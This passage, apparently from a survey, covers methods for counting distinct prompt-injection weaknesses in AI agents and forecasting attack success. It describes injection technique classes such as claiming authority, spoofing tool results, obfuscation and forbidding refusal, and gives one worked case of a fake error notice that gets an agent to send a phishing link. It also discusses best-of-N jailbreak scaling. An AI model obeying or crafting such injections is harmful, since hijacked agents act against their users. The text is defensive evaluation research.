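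Agent Security Bench, for example, has 2,000 attack templates. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of how attackers construct injections, found that these templates repeat the same 400 tool names and otherwise differ only in the text wrapped around them. The number of attacks drops from 2,000 to five if we count wrappers instead of strings.

### Distance between texts

The easiest way to separate injections is to have a program compare their words or embeddings and treat distant texts as different attacks. A search that is rewarded for distance can earn the reward with superficial changes, as RL-Hammer's attacker did with capital letters and irrelevant sentences. PISmith, another trained attacker, gets a bonus for unpredictable word choices instead. In PIPETTE, He and colleagues point out that this bonus shrinks once the attacks succeed often enough, so the attacker has less incentive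 to explore after it finds an attack it can repeat.

Embedding distance can mislead even when nobody is trying to exploit it. Damianakis and Psounis took 4,663 attack templates from thirteen benchmarks, removed the attacker's request from each, and grouped the templates' embeddings into 33 clusters. They then compared the clusters with technique labels, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is a perfect match. An ordinary embedding model scored 0.36, and the same model scored 0.51 when instructed to represent how a text is built rather than what it asks for. Grouping the templates by source benchmark scored 0.40, slightly better than the ordinary embeddings.

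Even the better embeddings mostly worked only within a single benchmark. Within one benchmark, two templates with the same techniques shared a cluster 98% of the time, compared with 39% for templates with different techniques. Across benchmarks, templates with identical techniques shared a cluster only 0.3% of the time, while random pairs did so 15% of the time. Each team's writing style affected the clustering more than the technique did, so counting weaknesses by embedding distance would count one technique used by two teams as two weaknesses.

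### A catalogue of techniques

A taxonomy avoids this by naming the techniques in advance. In their taxonomy, PIAtlas, Damianakis and Psounis hold the attacker's request fixed and identify six other parts of the text that an attacker can change to make a model comply. Each part defines a class, and the classes divide into 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques.

| Class | What the attacker changes | Example of a technique |
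|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | Presenting the request as a step in the user's task |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source | Imitating the result of a tool call |
| Obfuscation | How readable the text is to a filter | Encoding the request |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply | Claiming authority |
| Scenario framing | The situation in which the model judges the request | Setting the request in a fiction |
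| Output coercion | The form of the response | Forbidding a refusal |

The labels apply to stretches of text, so one injection can have several. Claiming in prose to be the boss is social engineering, while putting the same claim in a fake system tag is structural spoofing. AgentDojo's standard injection combines three classes: it is written as if by the user, sits inside a tag that looks like an official notice, and adds a step to the task. The median template in the collection has two classes and three techniques.

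A language model assigned the labels and had to quote the words behind each one. One of the two researchers then labelled 300 templates without seeing the model's answers. Agreement was high, at 0.97 for classes and 0.92 for techniques on a scale where 1 is perfect. Outsiders would probably agree less, because the researcher had helped write the definitions and was therefore more likely to apply them as intended.

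It is harder to test whether six classes are enough. Damianakis and Psounis went through 1,488 categories from 44 earlier schemes and found none that needed a seventh class, though they did the matching themselves. They describe the six classes as a heuristic and give rules for adding more.

Even an imperfect catalogue shows what a test set leaves out. The AgentDojo templates use four of the six classes, and InjecAgent's use two. Neither benchmark has a template based on scenario framing. Obfuscation appears in 5% of the templates from the thirteen benchmarks but in 69% of a sample from LLMail-Inject, a competition to attack a defended email assistant. Only about 2% of that competition's distinct submissions succeeded, so the 69% reflects what attackers tried and is weak evidence of what worked.

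PIAtlas deliberately leaves out where an injection enters and what it makes the agent do. A count of techniques therefore covers only one of the three parts of an attack surface.

### Consequence, technique and entry point

ASPIRE, by He and colleagues (a different team from PIPETTE's), counts each combination of consequence, injection method and environment as one vulnerability, however many injections achieve it. An environment is an entry point, such as a calendar or a channel title. Suppose a fake administrative notice in a calendar entry makes the agent send an email. Fifty rewordings of that notice add nothing to the count, but if the same notice also works from a shared file, the count rises by one.

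However, the total depends on how finely the tester divides the categories. A tester who splits "sends a file" into "sends a spreadsheet" and "sends a PDF" can nearly double some counts without finding anything new. Triple counts are comparable only between campaigns that use the same categories.

He and colleagues also measure how evenly the triples spread over the categories of one part, such as the consequences. Suppose there are $K$ categories and a share $p_k$ of the triples falls in category $k$. The normalised Shannon entropy is

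$$H_{\text{norm}}=\frac{-\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\ln p_k}{\ln K},$$

which is 0 when every triple falls in one category and 1 when they are spread equally over all $K$. The Gini-Simpson index is

$$D=1-\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k^2,$$

the probability that two triples drawn at random, with replacement, belong to different categories. For small samples they use a corrected version that draws without replacement.

The two measures can rank the same campaigns differently. Suppose there are four kinds of consequence and two campaigns find ten triples each. The first campaign finds seven of one kind and one of each of the others, while the second finds five each of two kinds. Entropy is higher for the first campaign (0.68 against 0.50) because it gives more weight to rare categories. The Gini-Simpson index is slightly higher for the second (0.50 against 0.48) because it falls mainly when one category dominates.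 Neither measure depends on the total, so a campaign with eight well-spread triples can score higher than one with ninety. For this reason, evaluators must also report the plain count.

In ASPIRE, the spread over methods was almost the same for all four attacker models, with entropies between 0.77 and 0.79. The spread over consequences varied much more, from 0.90 with Gemini 3.7 Flash as the attacker to 0.59 with the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The weaker model disguised its injections in about as many ways but aimed mostly at a few kinds of harm.

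ASPIRE divides its search between two language models. The Explore expert proposes consequences and entry points that have no confirmed success yet, and the Exploit expert repairs attacks that nearly worked and extends those that already work. He et al. ran each expert alone.

| Version | Attack success rate | Distinct triples |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit expert only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Explore expert only | 40.0% | 81 |
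| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

The Exploit expert has the higher ASR of the two but found less than a third as many vulnerabilities. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because on its own the Exploit expert could work only on candidates from an initial reading of the agent's tools. The pair may also have run more tests than either expert alone, since each expert proposes up to eight per round. Neither point fully explains the gap between 24 and 81 vulnerabilities.

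ASR and the number of triples also rank defences differently in He and colleagues' tests. PIGuard, the filter also tested with AutoDojo, lowered ASPIRE's ASR on AgentDojo the most, from 52.4% to 42.0%, and cut the triples from 96 to 84. MELON, which re-runs the agent with the user's request hidden to see which actions do not depend on it, barely changed the ASR on AgentDojo (51.0%) but left only 78 triples. All six injection methods still worked against every defence. A developer who wanted the fewest open routes would therefore pick MELON despite its higher ASR on AgentDojo, but these are single campaigns and the two defences differ by six triples.

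### Sweeping the catalogue or refining one seed

A tester can also build coverage into the search. AutoPI, the attacker that Damianakis and Psounis built on PIAtlas, works through the catalogue one sub-technique at a time. For each scenario, the attacker model receives the user's task, the attacker's goal and the definition of one sub-technique, and writes a short injection that uses that sub-technique. The prompt also includes the document in which the injection will appear, so that the model can match its style.

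If the injection fails, a judge model reads the run and picks a reason from a fixed list, for example that the agent treated the injected text as data and ignored it. The judge adds a one-sentence explanation but no advice. The attacker model later uses this feedback to write three more variants of the same sub-technique. Each scenario therefore gets at most $1+132\times 4=529$ attempts, made up of one initial seed plus a first attempt and three variants for each of 132 sub-techniques (the published list plus one addition).

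In the Slack scenario with the phishing link, the seventh attempt succeeded against Qwen3.6-35B. It used the status-message sub-technique, with a fake error notice saying that the summary had been blocked and that a link should be sent instead.

The sweep and the campaign that refined the strong seed each made 529 attempts. The sweep broke fewer AgentDojo scenarios (42.9% against 67.0%) but succeeded with more techniques (31 against 20). The refining campaign had used all 20 of its techniques by attempt 100, and the remaining 429 attempts raised the ASR without adding any. About 99% of its successes kept at least one technique from the seed. The sweep had used 24 techniques by attempt 100 and was still finding new ones later.

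Refining's advantage in ASR depends on a good seed. AgentDojo's seed broke none of the 41 scenarios in IPI Arena, a benchmark drawn from the public competition run by Dziemian and colleagues. Refining that seed broke 12 scenarios, while the sweep broke 14. That difference is small, but the bad seed clearly removed the 24-point lead that refining had on AgentDojo.

Damianakis and Psounis also ran three attackers designed for a high ASR. PIMiner, which draws on a library of strategies it builds beforehand, succeeded with 22 techniques. Climbing the Hill and AutoDojo each succeeded with 21. Climbing the Hill broke about twice as many scenarios as the sweep, but over 99% of its successful injections included a claim of authority. Fixing that one weakness might stop a large share of these injections, or the other techniques in them might be enough to succeed without it.

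### Whether the technique counts are fair

AutoPI takes its ideas from PIAtlas, which is also used to score the sweep, so the sweep might look diverse only because its ideas came from the scoring standard. Damianakis and Psounis checked for this in several ways.

Three separate calls to Claude Opus 5.5 labelled the techniques in each successful injection from its text alone, and a technique counted if at least two of the three calls identified it. Only 78% of the sweep's successes contained the technique that AutoPI had asked for, so a log of intended techniques would have been wrong for the other 22%.

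The labels from a single call were good but not perfect, scoring 0.89 for techniques and 0.95 for classes against a reference in which one of the researchers settled the disputed cases. The model provider's safety filter blocked 5.2% of the calls, which excluded about 10% of PIMiner's broken scenarios and 5% of Climbing the Hill's. These exclusions could have removed a rare technique or two from the competitors' counts, but they are unlikely to explain the nine-technique gap between PIMiner and the sweep.

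A campaign with more successes has more chances to include a rare technique, so they compared the attackers at equal numbers of successes. They drew many random samples of the same size from each attacker's successes and averaged the number of distinct techniques per sample. Ecologists call this rarefaction and use it to compare species counts between forests where they caught different numbers of insects.

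| Attacker | Techniques in 98 successes (AgentDojo) | Techniques in 8 successes (IPI Arena) |
|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, full sweep | 22.9 | 8.8 |
| PIMiner | 20.4 | 16.9 |
| AutoDojo | 18.9 | – |
| Climbing the Hill | 16.5 | 13.5 |
| AutoPI, refining the seed | 14.9 | 7.4 |

The sweep's lead over PIMiner shrinks to 2.5 techniques on AgentDojo, and PIMiner leads on IPI Arena. This is because PIMiner uses about five techniques in each injection and the sweep uses fewer than two, so a few successful PIMiner injections cover much of the catalogue.

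The labels record which techniques an injection contains, but an injection with five techniques may work because of only one. To find out which, a tester would have to remove the techniques one at a time and rerun the agent, much as Miller and colleagues debugged their crashes. Without this test, counts for attackers that write long, composite injections are probably too high.

Damianakis and Psounis compared the variety of the 98-success samples using two embedding models, but the results were inconclusive. The sweep's and PIMiner's samples were about equally varied under one model, while PIMiner's was more varied under the other.

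### More successes and a weaker defence

The distinction between successful attacks and distinct weaknesses matters to developers who retrain an agent on the attacks that worked. PIPETTE tested whether a larger collection of successful attacks gives a better defence. The researchers ran RL-Hammer and PISmith against the small open model Qwen3-4B on 560 scenarios from AgentDyn. RL-Hammer collected 4,282 successful injections and PISmith collected 7,132. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to retrain one copy of the model on each collection, and attacked both copies on 40 scenarios from AgentDojo with three methods not used in training.

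The most successful of the three methods worked against the copy trained on the larger collection in 19 of the 40 scenarios and against the other copy in 11. He and colleagues think the extra examples taught the agent little because PISmith had applied the same few strategies to more tasks.

The 40 scenarios are weak evidence for this. Treating the two groups as separate samples gives a 95% interval of about −1 to 41 points for the 20-point gap. Both copies faced the same scenarios, so a list of which ones each copy lost might be more decisive than the totals. The other three comparisons, which used another model or another training method, differed by only one or two scenarios each (11 against 10, 8 against 6, and 5 against 6), and the last went in the opposite direction.

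He et al. chose the scenarios because simple attacks had already succeeded on the untrained model, so the percentages don't estimate how often a typical task would fail. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) fairly calls the test small and tough.

PIPETTE itself gives somewhat better support for the explanation. After each success, a language model describes how the injection redirected the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. A program condenses the descriptions into 32 recurring strategies, and a grader model scores from 0 to 1 how fully these explain a new injection. PIPETTE's bonus for a new strategy is then

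$$r_{\text{cov}}=\text{success}\times(1-\text{share explained}),$$

where success is 1 or 0. A garbled text earns nothing because it fails. The program rebuilds the list every 25 training steps and keeps the old entries, so the attacker can't live off one new idea or return later to a forgotten one.

This attacker collected even more successes, 8,299, but the copy trained on them lost only 8 of the 40 scenarios, so a large collection is not harmful in itself. By the grader's score, the strategies in this collection also explained about 60% of an unseen set of attacks, while RL-Hammer's stayed near 20%. These results fit the idea that variety matters more than volume, but the collections differed in size and in how the attackers sampled them. Nobody has checked the grader against human labels, and an attacker that trains against a grader may eventually learn to fool it.

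### The chance that the next success is new

All these counts describe the weaknesses a campaign found. A developer who has fixed them also wants to know how many the campaign missed. Ecologists have the same problem when they trap insects in a rainforest and want to know how many species they haven't caught.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied their methods to software fuzzing. Each test input is like a trapped insect, and its species is whatever the tester wants to count, such as the path the input takes through the program. Böhme's central idea is that nearly all the available information about unseen species comes from the species seen only once or twice. Few species are likely to be missing if most have turned up many times, but if many have turned up only once, the tester has probably narrowly missed others.

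*Assurances in Software Testing (2018)* stresses that the approach does not depend on the programming language, the kind of fault or the tool that generates the tests. For agents, each confirmed successful attack can be counted as an individual, and the technique it uses as its species.

Assume for now that each success uses exactly one technique and that successes are independent draws in which technique $i$ has probability $q_i$. After $n$ successes, the next one is new if its technique has not yet appeared. The expected probability of this is

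$$\mathbb{E}[U_n]=\sum_i q_i(1-q_i)^n.$$

Let $f_1$ be the number of techniques seen exactly once. Technique $i$ can appear in any one of the $n$ positions and must be absent from the other $n-1$, so

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[f_1]}{n}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i n\,q_i(1-q_i)^{n-1}=\sum_i q_i(1-q_i)^{n-1}.$$

The right-hand side is the expected chance, after $n-1$ successes, that the next success will show a new technique. This chance is almost the same after $n$ successes, so the Good-Turing method estimates it as $f_1/n$, the share of successes whose technique appeared only once. The estimate requires no assumption about how many techniques exist or how common each one is.

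Suppose a campaign has 200 successes using 40 distinct techniques, of which 12 appeared once and 6 appeared twice. (PIAtlas has only 34 techniques, so the example assumes a longer catalogue.) The estimated chance that the next success uses a new technique is $12/200=6\%$, so the tester can expect to need about 17 more successes to find the next new technique.

### A lower bound on the number of techniques

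The Good-Turing estimate doesn't say how many techniques remain, because 6% could be one fairly common technique or hundreds of rare ones. The statistician Anne Chao found a lower bound that uses $f_2$, the number of techniques seen exactly twice. Let $f_0$ be the number not seen at all. The expected counts are

$$\mathbb{E}[f_0]=\sum_i(1-q_i)^n,\qquad \mathbb{E}[f_2]=\frac{n(n-1)}{2}\sum_i q_i^2(1-q_i)^{n-2}.$$

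The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, which limits a sum of products by the sums of squares, gives

$$\Big(\sum_i q_i(1-q_i)^{n-1}\Big)^2\le\Big(\sum_i(1-q_i)^n\Big)\Big(\sum_i q_i^2(1-q_i)^{n-2}\Big).$$

Replacing each sum with its expected count and rearranging gives

$$\mathbb{E}[f_0]\ge\frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}[f_1]^2}{2\,\mathbb{E}[f_2]}.$$

In the example, $\frac{199}{200}\times\frac{12^2}{2\times 6}\approx 12$, so there are at least about 52 techniques, and the campaign has found at most about 77% of them.

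The bound is exact when all techniques are equally likely. It can be far too low when some are extremely rare, since a technique that turns up once in a million successes hardly affects $f_1$ or $f_2$. It is also sensitive to small counts. The formula would give 64 if only 3 techniques had appeared twice.

The bound adds little for a catalogue with a fixed length. The AutoPI sweep succeeded with 31 of 34 techniques, so at most three more techniques in the catalogue could work. The bound is more useful for open-ended categories, such as ASPIRE's triples or the strategies that PIPETTE's language model describes in free text.

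### When a campaign finds nothing

Böhme also uses the Good-Turing estimate for residual risk, the chance that a vulnerability remains when testing has found none. He defines a species as a path through the program combined with whether the program crashed. The first crash would then be a new species, so the chance that the next input produces a new species is an upper limit on the chance that it causes a first crash.

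An agent's tester could define a species as a sequence of tool calls combined with the success checker's verdict. If 2,000 independent attempts produced no success and 30 species appeared only once, the chance that the next attempt succeeds would be at most about 1.5%. The verdict has to be part of the species because a hijacked agent may call the same tools as an obedient one. In the Slack scenario, for example, the agent messages Alice either way.

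This limit is rather loose, because most new tool sequences are harmless. It also applies only to the next attempt by the same fuzzer. Böhme notes that all such claims cover only the inputs that the fuzzer can generate from its seeds and mutations. A fuzzer that only paraphrases could therefore reach a residual risk near zero even if a person could break the agent in an afternoon with a new kind of attack.

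### Adaptive search and early stopping

The formulas assume independent draws from an unchanging distribution, but an adaptive search deliberately chooses new inputs based on earlier results. In the example with 200 successes, suppose the fuzzer mutates each of the 12 injections whose technique appeared once, and each produces one more success with the same technique. No technique is then a singleton, so Good-Turing estimates a 0% chance of finding a new technique and Chao's bound falls to 40, although the added successes provide no information about the missing techniques.

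The estimate can also be too high. Böhme ran the fuzzer AFL on an image library for a week. After 12 hours it had found 4,944 paths, 447 of them once and 70 twice, which gives an estimated total of about 6,370. After a week AFL had found 5,392 paths, and the estimate had dropped to 5,408. The early estimate, which was supposed to be a lower bound, was therefore probably too high by almost a thousand. A plausible reason is that AFL had only just reached some regions of the program, so their paths looked rare until it began to mutate the inputs that led there.

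A related forecast for the same program missed a jump in coverage. Ten minutes into a campaign, AFL had covered 70.5% of the program's statements, and the extrapolation gave 71.7% for the fifteenth minute. Actual coverage was 83.3%, which Böhme attributes to the adaptive search.

Böhme still found the estimates reasonably accurate across six programs and a total of 8.2 months of fuzzing, and they improved as the inputs accumulated. But AFL had generated over 60 million inputs in those first 12 hours. A campaign against an agent may have a few hundred successes, many of them descended from the same seed, so the distortion could easily be larger.

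Stopping at the first success causes a different problem. Suppose three techniques work in every scenario and the fuzzer always tries them in the same order. After 200 broken scenarios, it has recorded the first technique 200 times and never recorded the other two, so both formulas indicate that nothing is missing.

AutoPI has a mild form of this problem. It stops at the first success, and it tries most kinds of structural spoofing early and obfuscation late. Damianakis and Psounis therefore treat its obfuscation count as conservative. Trying the techniques in random order would remove the systematic part of the bias. Continuing to the end of the budget after a success, at least in a random sample of scenarios, would show which other techniques also work.

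Labelling errors matter more here than in an ordinary count, because a single mistake can create a false technique that appears once. If 4 of the 12 singletons in the example were errors, the real figures would be 36 techniques seen, a 4% chance of a new one, and a lower bound of about 41 instead of 52. Someone should therefore read every success behind a singleton before using either formula. For 12 injections, this takes an hour.

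A better design treats a whole campaign as one draw. The tester runs several campaigns with different random seeds and different starting injections, and records which techniques each one found. The search within a campaign can then be adaptive to any degree, as long as the campaigns are independent of each other. This design also allows for injections that use several techniques, since Böhme describes a version of the model in which one draw can belong to many species.

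For example, suppose ten campaigns find 18 techniques, with 6 found by only one campaign and 3 by exactly two. By the same reasoning as before, an eleventh campaign should find about $6/10=0.6$ new techniques on average. The lower bound on the total is $18+\frac{9}{10}\times\frac{6^2}{2\times 3}\approx 23$. Ten campaigns need ten times as many attempts as one, but each can be short because Nasr and colleagues' searches mostly stopped improving after 100 to 200 attempts. If all ten use the same mutator, any technique it never produces will be missing from every count.

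## How success grows with the number of attempts

The usual measure of how many attempts an attacker needs to succeed is ASR@k, the share of scenarios broken at least once within $k$ attempts. A count of techniques doesn't show this. Measuring ASR@k directly would take many separate series of $k$ attempts, but if the attempts are independent, one longer series is enough.

### Estimating ASR@k from recorded attempts

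Suppose a tester runs $n$ attempts in one scenario and $c$ of them succeed. Each attempt uses a fresh injection from the same mutator, so each has the same probability $\mu$ of success, whatever happened before it. The chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-\mu)^k$. Replacing $\mu$ with $c/n$ in this formula gives an estimate that is too low on average, because random errors in $c/n$ raise the average of $(1-c/n)^k$.

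A better method is to imagine drawing $k$ of the $n$ recorded attempts at random. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ possible draws, and $\binom{n-c}{k}$ of them contain only failures. The share with at least one success is

$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

This estimate is unbiased because all $k$ attempts in any given set fail with probability $(1-\mu)^k$, and the formula averages over all such sets. With 2 successes in 100 attempts, it puts the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts at $1-\frac{50\times 49}{100\times 99}\approx 75\%$. Substituting the observed rate of 2% for $\mu$ in $1-(1-\mu)^k$ gives only 64%. ASR@k is the average of the unbiased estimate over all scenarios. The formula requires $n\ge k$, so it doesn't apply to more attempts than the tester recorded.

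The formula comes from tests of code-writing models, where it is called pass@k. Dinu and Zeba (2026), in *Cortex*, apply it to attacks and state that it is unbiased if the trials are independent and have the same probability of success. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that the formula is exact for the recorded attempts however they were produced, but describes an attacker's chances only if the attempts differ. If both the injection and the agent's output are fixed, all 100 of 100 attempts are identical. A quick check is to divide the number of distinct responses by the number of attempts. The result should be close to 1.

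Adaptive attempts fail the condition even when they all differ. The fortieth injection in an adaptive search builds on 39 failures, so it could not have come first, yet the formula treats every order as equally likely. In *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), for example, a language model revises each failed injection using feedback from the agent's run, and the search stops at the first success. If the first success comes at attempt 40, the formula gives a 25% chance of success within 10 attempts, although the first 10 all failed. In that study, injections that succeeded on only a few percent of tasks when replayed unchanged reached success rates of up to 95.41% with revision.

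Stopping at the first success distorts the estimate even when attempts are independent. If the true single-attempt rate is 5%, the estimated rate, one divided by the number of attempts, averages about 16%. For an adaptive search, the tester should instead keep the attempts in the order they were made and report the share of scenarios broken by attempt $k$, treating each campaign as one trial.

### Two agents with the same single-attempt rate

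If attempts are independent and $\mu_s$ is again the average success rate over the mutator's wordings in scenario $s$, then over a set of scenarios $S$,

$$\text{ASR@}k=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\big[1-(1-\mu_s)^k\big].$$

Suppose attackers hijack each of two agents in 5% of single attempts. The uniform agent has a 5% chance of being hijacked per attempt in every scenario. The all-or-nothing agent always obeys the injection in 5% of scenarios and never does in the rest. After 50 independent attempts in each scenario, the attacker has hijacked the uniform agent in $1-0.95^{50}\approx 92\%$ of scenarios, but the all-or-nothing agent in still only 5%.

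| Attempts per scenario | Uniform agent | Mixed agent | All-or-nothing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 24% | 5% |
| 50 | 92% | 42% | 5% |
| 200 | over 99.9% | 56% | 5% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 68% | 5% |

The mixed agent is probably more typical. Its rates follow a Beta distribution, which describes quantities between 0 and 1, with parameters 0.2 and 3.8. A few of its scenarios break easily, but about a third have a rate below 0.1%.

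The uniform and all-or-nothing agents have the highest and lowest possible ASR@k for a given single-attempt ASR. Each extra point of $\mu_s$ adds less to the chance of success within $k$ attempts than the previous one did, so spreading the same average unevenly over scenarios can only lower ASR@k. ASR@k also can't fall below the single-attempt rate. An agent with a single-attempt ASR of 5% can therefore have an ASR@50 anywhere from 5% to 92%.

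The two agents also need different defences. Limiting each attacker to a few attempts would protect the uniform agent quite well but do nothing for the all-or-nothing agent. But testing each scenario once reveals every scenario in which the all-or-nothing agent fails, and the developer can then fix them.

Real agents have come close to both patterns. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks by the security firm Gray Swan succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. A uniform agent with the same starting rate would reach 38% with ten attempts and 99% with a hundred, so Opus 4.5 looked nearly uniform over ten attempts but not over a hundred. Claude Haiku 5.5 was much closer to all-or-nothing when Damianakis and Psounis attacked it. AgentDojo's fixed injection broke 4 of 97 scenarios on the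 first attempt, and their full sweep of up to 529 attempts per scenario raised the total only to 6.

The same arithmetic applies to wordings within a scenario. The earlier agent always obeys one wording in ten and never obeys the others. Fifty new wordings will almost certainly include one that works, while repeating one randomly chosen wording 50 times has only a 10% chance of success. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) reports a large effect of this kind for harmful requests to chatbots. With 500 attempts, altering the request each time succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests as resending the original.

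Repeating the same wording also helps, because a model's output is random too. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) models new wordings and repeated runs as separate budgets. With the values fitted to five small open models, only the first few repeats of a wording are about as useful as new wordings, and returns diminish after roughly 2 to 15 repeats, depending on the model.

### Where the power laws come from

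Hughes and colleagues made up to 10,000 random variations of each of 159 harmful requests, for example by scrambling letters or changing capitals. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, they succeeded on 41% of requests within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000. For most models, the results fitted a power law,

$$-\ln(\text{ASR@}k)\approx a\,k^{-b},$$

with constants $a$ and $b$ that depend on the model and the type of input. Extrapolating from 1,000 attempts to between 7,200 and 10,000 gave an average error of 4.6 percentage points. The forecasts were consistently too low for the models that broke most often.

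This pattern is puzzling, because a single request should not follow a power law. The chance that it survives $k$ independent attempts is $(1-\mu)^k\approx e^{-k\mu}$, which falls exponentially. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, showed that the power law comes from averaging over requests with very different rates. Suppose that the density of requests with a rate near zero is $C\mu^{b-1}$. The share still unbroken after many attempts is then about

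$$\int_0^\infty e^{-k\mu}\,C\mu^{b-1}\,d\mu=C\,\Gamma(b)\,k^{-b},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which here only sets a constant. Easy requests drop out early, and the slow progress afterwards depends on how many requests have tiny but nonzero rates. A small $b$ means that there are many of them. The mixed agent in the table has $b=0.2$, so halving its unbroken share takes about $2^{1/0.2}=32$ times as many attempts.

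Schaeffer and colleagues also explained why Llama 3 8B was an exception. The attack eventually succeeded on every request, so there was no such group of very hard ones, and the success rate rose faster than a power law.

If the spread of rates determines the curve, a tester can estimate the spread from a short test and calculate the rest. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, fit a Beta distribution to the number of successes on each request, then extend the measured curve from $n$ attempts to a larger number $N$:

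$$\text{ASR@}N\approx 1-(1-\text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

Here $\alpha$, the Beta distribution's first parameter, corresponds to $b$. The mixed agent reaches 49% at 100 attempts, so the formula forecasts $1-0.51\times 0.1^{0.2}\approx 68\%$ at 1,000, as in the table.

Feng and colleagues tested this on twelve combinations of attacker, chatbot and judge. Using 100 attempts per request, their forecasts of ASR@1000 were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. Plugging each request's observed rate into $1-(1-\mu)^N$ gave an error of 12.04 points, mainly because a request with no success in 100 attempts gets a rate of zero, so the formula predicts that it will never succeed. The new method's average error rose to 2.9 points when only 40 of the 159 requests were available.

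Biroli disputes the power law, which requires a constant exponent. In experiments on small open models, the exponent rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at hundreds of attempts. Biroli's model has fewer requests with extremely low success rates than a Beta distribution does, so its unbroken share shrinks faster after many attempts. When it was fitted to 100 wordings and extrapolated to 10,000, its estimates of the unbroken share were off by a factor of about 1.2 on two Qwen models, compared with 1.7 to 2 for the Beta method.

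The fit behind these forecasts used 300 runs of each of the 100 wordings, or 30,000 runs per request, three times the 10,000 attempts it forecast. On one of these models, people agreed with only 14% of the main judge's "harmful" verdicts. The forecasts remained accurate with a stricter judge, so the shape of the curve seems fairly robust, but any forecast predicts only the chosen judge's verdicts.

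The set of requests also affects the shape of the curve. Once every request except the hardest has almost certainly succeeded, the average failure rate depends almost entirely on that one request and falls exponentially. Biroli saw this after about 100 attempts on one model with 400 requests. It happened sooner with smaller sets, so a benchmark with a few dozen scenarios may never show a clean power law.

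### Forecasting the strongest injection

ASR@k measures whether any of k attempts is likely to succeed, but not how dangerous the best injection will be. An injection that succeeds half the time is much more dangerous than one that succeeds once in a thousand runs. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses a small sample of prompts to forecast the highest success probability in a large collection. For injections, this would be the maximum of $p(x,s)$ over the wordings drawn from a mutator.

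Jones and colleagues measure the probability $p$ that each prompt produces the unwanted output and convert it to a score, $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$. Extreme-value theory, which is also used to study record floods and heat waves, suggests that for many distributions, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls in a straight line as that score increases among the highest scores. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it. With 1,000 prompts, those ten cover roughly the top 1% to 0.1%, and extending the line gives the score expected of the best prompt in 100,000.

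In tests of dangerous chemical and biological information, 86% of forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true maximum. In a wider set of tests, 72% were that close, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some forecasts must have been far off. The method is more useful for showing that a strong prompt probably exists than for estimating its exact success rate.

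This method is also harder to use on agents. Jones and colleagues mostly read $p$ for a specific output from the model's token probabilities, which takes one pass through the model. The success of an injection usually depends on a sequence of tool calls, so the tester would have to estimate $p$ by replaying the injection many times. Replaying 1,000 injections 100 times each takes 100,000 runs, as many as the search the method is meant to replace. Since only the ten best injections matter, the tester could save most of those runs by dropping weak injections early.

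### When extrapolation is sound

All these forecasts assume that later attempts come from the same source as earlier ones. The evidence supports extrapolating by a factor of about ten for random variations on a fixed set of requests, and somewhat further with a well-fitted model. This evidence comes mostly from jailbreaks, but the same arithmetic applies to injections that a fuzzer generates without feedback.

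Extrapolating from early attempts can mislead when an adaptive search changes its behaviour partway through. AutoPI's full run against Qwen3.6-35B broke 10.4% of AgentDojo scenarios on the first attempt and 24.4% within 133 attempts, by which point it had tried each sub-technique once. A power law for the unbroken share, fitted to those two points, predicts that 28% of scenarios would be broken within 529 attempts. The actual figure was 42.9%, because after attempt 133 the search began using a judge's feedback to refine failed injections. A forecast can just as easily be too high if the search settles on one trick and stops improving.

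Some scenarios may also have a success rate of exactly zero. If an agent chooses its tools before it reads anything untrusted, no wording can make it call a tool it left out. A Beta distribution with positive parameters assigns zero probability to a rate of exactly zero, so its forecasts always approach 100% as the number of attempts grows. Data from a short test can't show that a rate is zero, because a very low rate often produces only failures too. The tester should exclude scenarios where the defence or a missing tool rules out success, and fit the curve to the rest.

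The success checker's false positives also distort forecasts, because a forecast fitted to them would wrongly predict a rare weakness in every scenario.

A tester can catch many of these problems by fitting the curve to the first tenth of the recorded attempts, using it to forecast the rest, and comparing the forecast with the recorded results. If the forecast fails, there is little reason to trust the curve beyond the recorded attempts.

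### What counts as a budget

The $k$ in ASR@k is usually the number of attempts, but attempts differ in how much computation they take. The attacker's model may write a single line or thousands of words of analysis before each attempt, and it may have needed days of training beforehand. The number of attempts actually run can also be smaller than the nominal number. On IPI Arena, AutoPI had a budget of 529 attempts but ran the agent an average of only 378 times per unbroken scenario, mainly because the model writing the injections refused some of the goals.

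Damianakis and Psounis therefore gave each attacker roughly the same amount of computation on AgentDojo. They set the limit at what AutoPI's full sweep had used, which was 147 million generated tokens, or about 51 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). The table shows the results against Qwen3.6-35B.

| Attacker | Training, GPU-hours | GPU-seconds per attempt, without training | Maximum attempts per scenario | ASR after one attempt | ASR at the compute limit |
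|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing the Hill | about 78 | 1.8 | 41 | 42.6% | 84.1% |
| AutoPI, refining the seed | 0 | 0.6 | 601 | 10.4% | 68.2% |
| PIMiner | about 2 | 14.4 | 32 | 31.9% | 57.3% |
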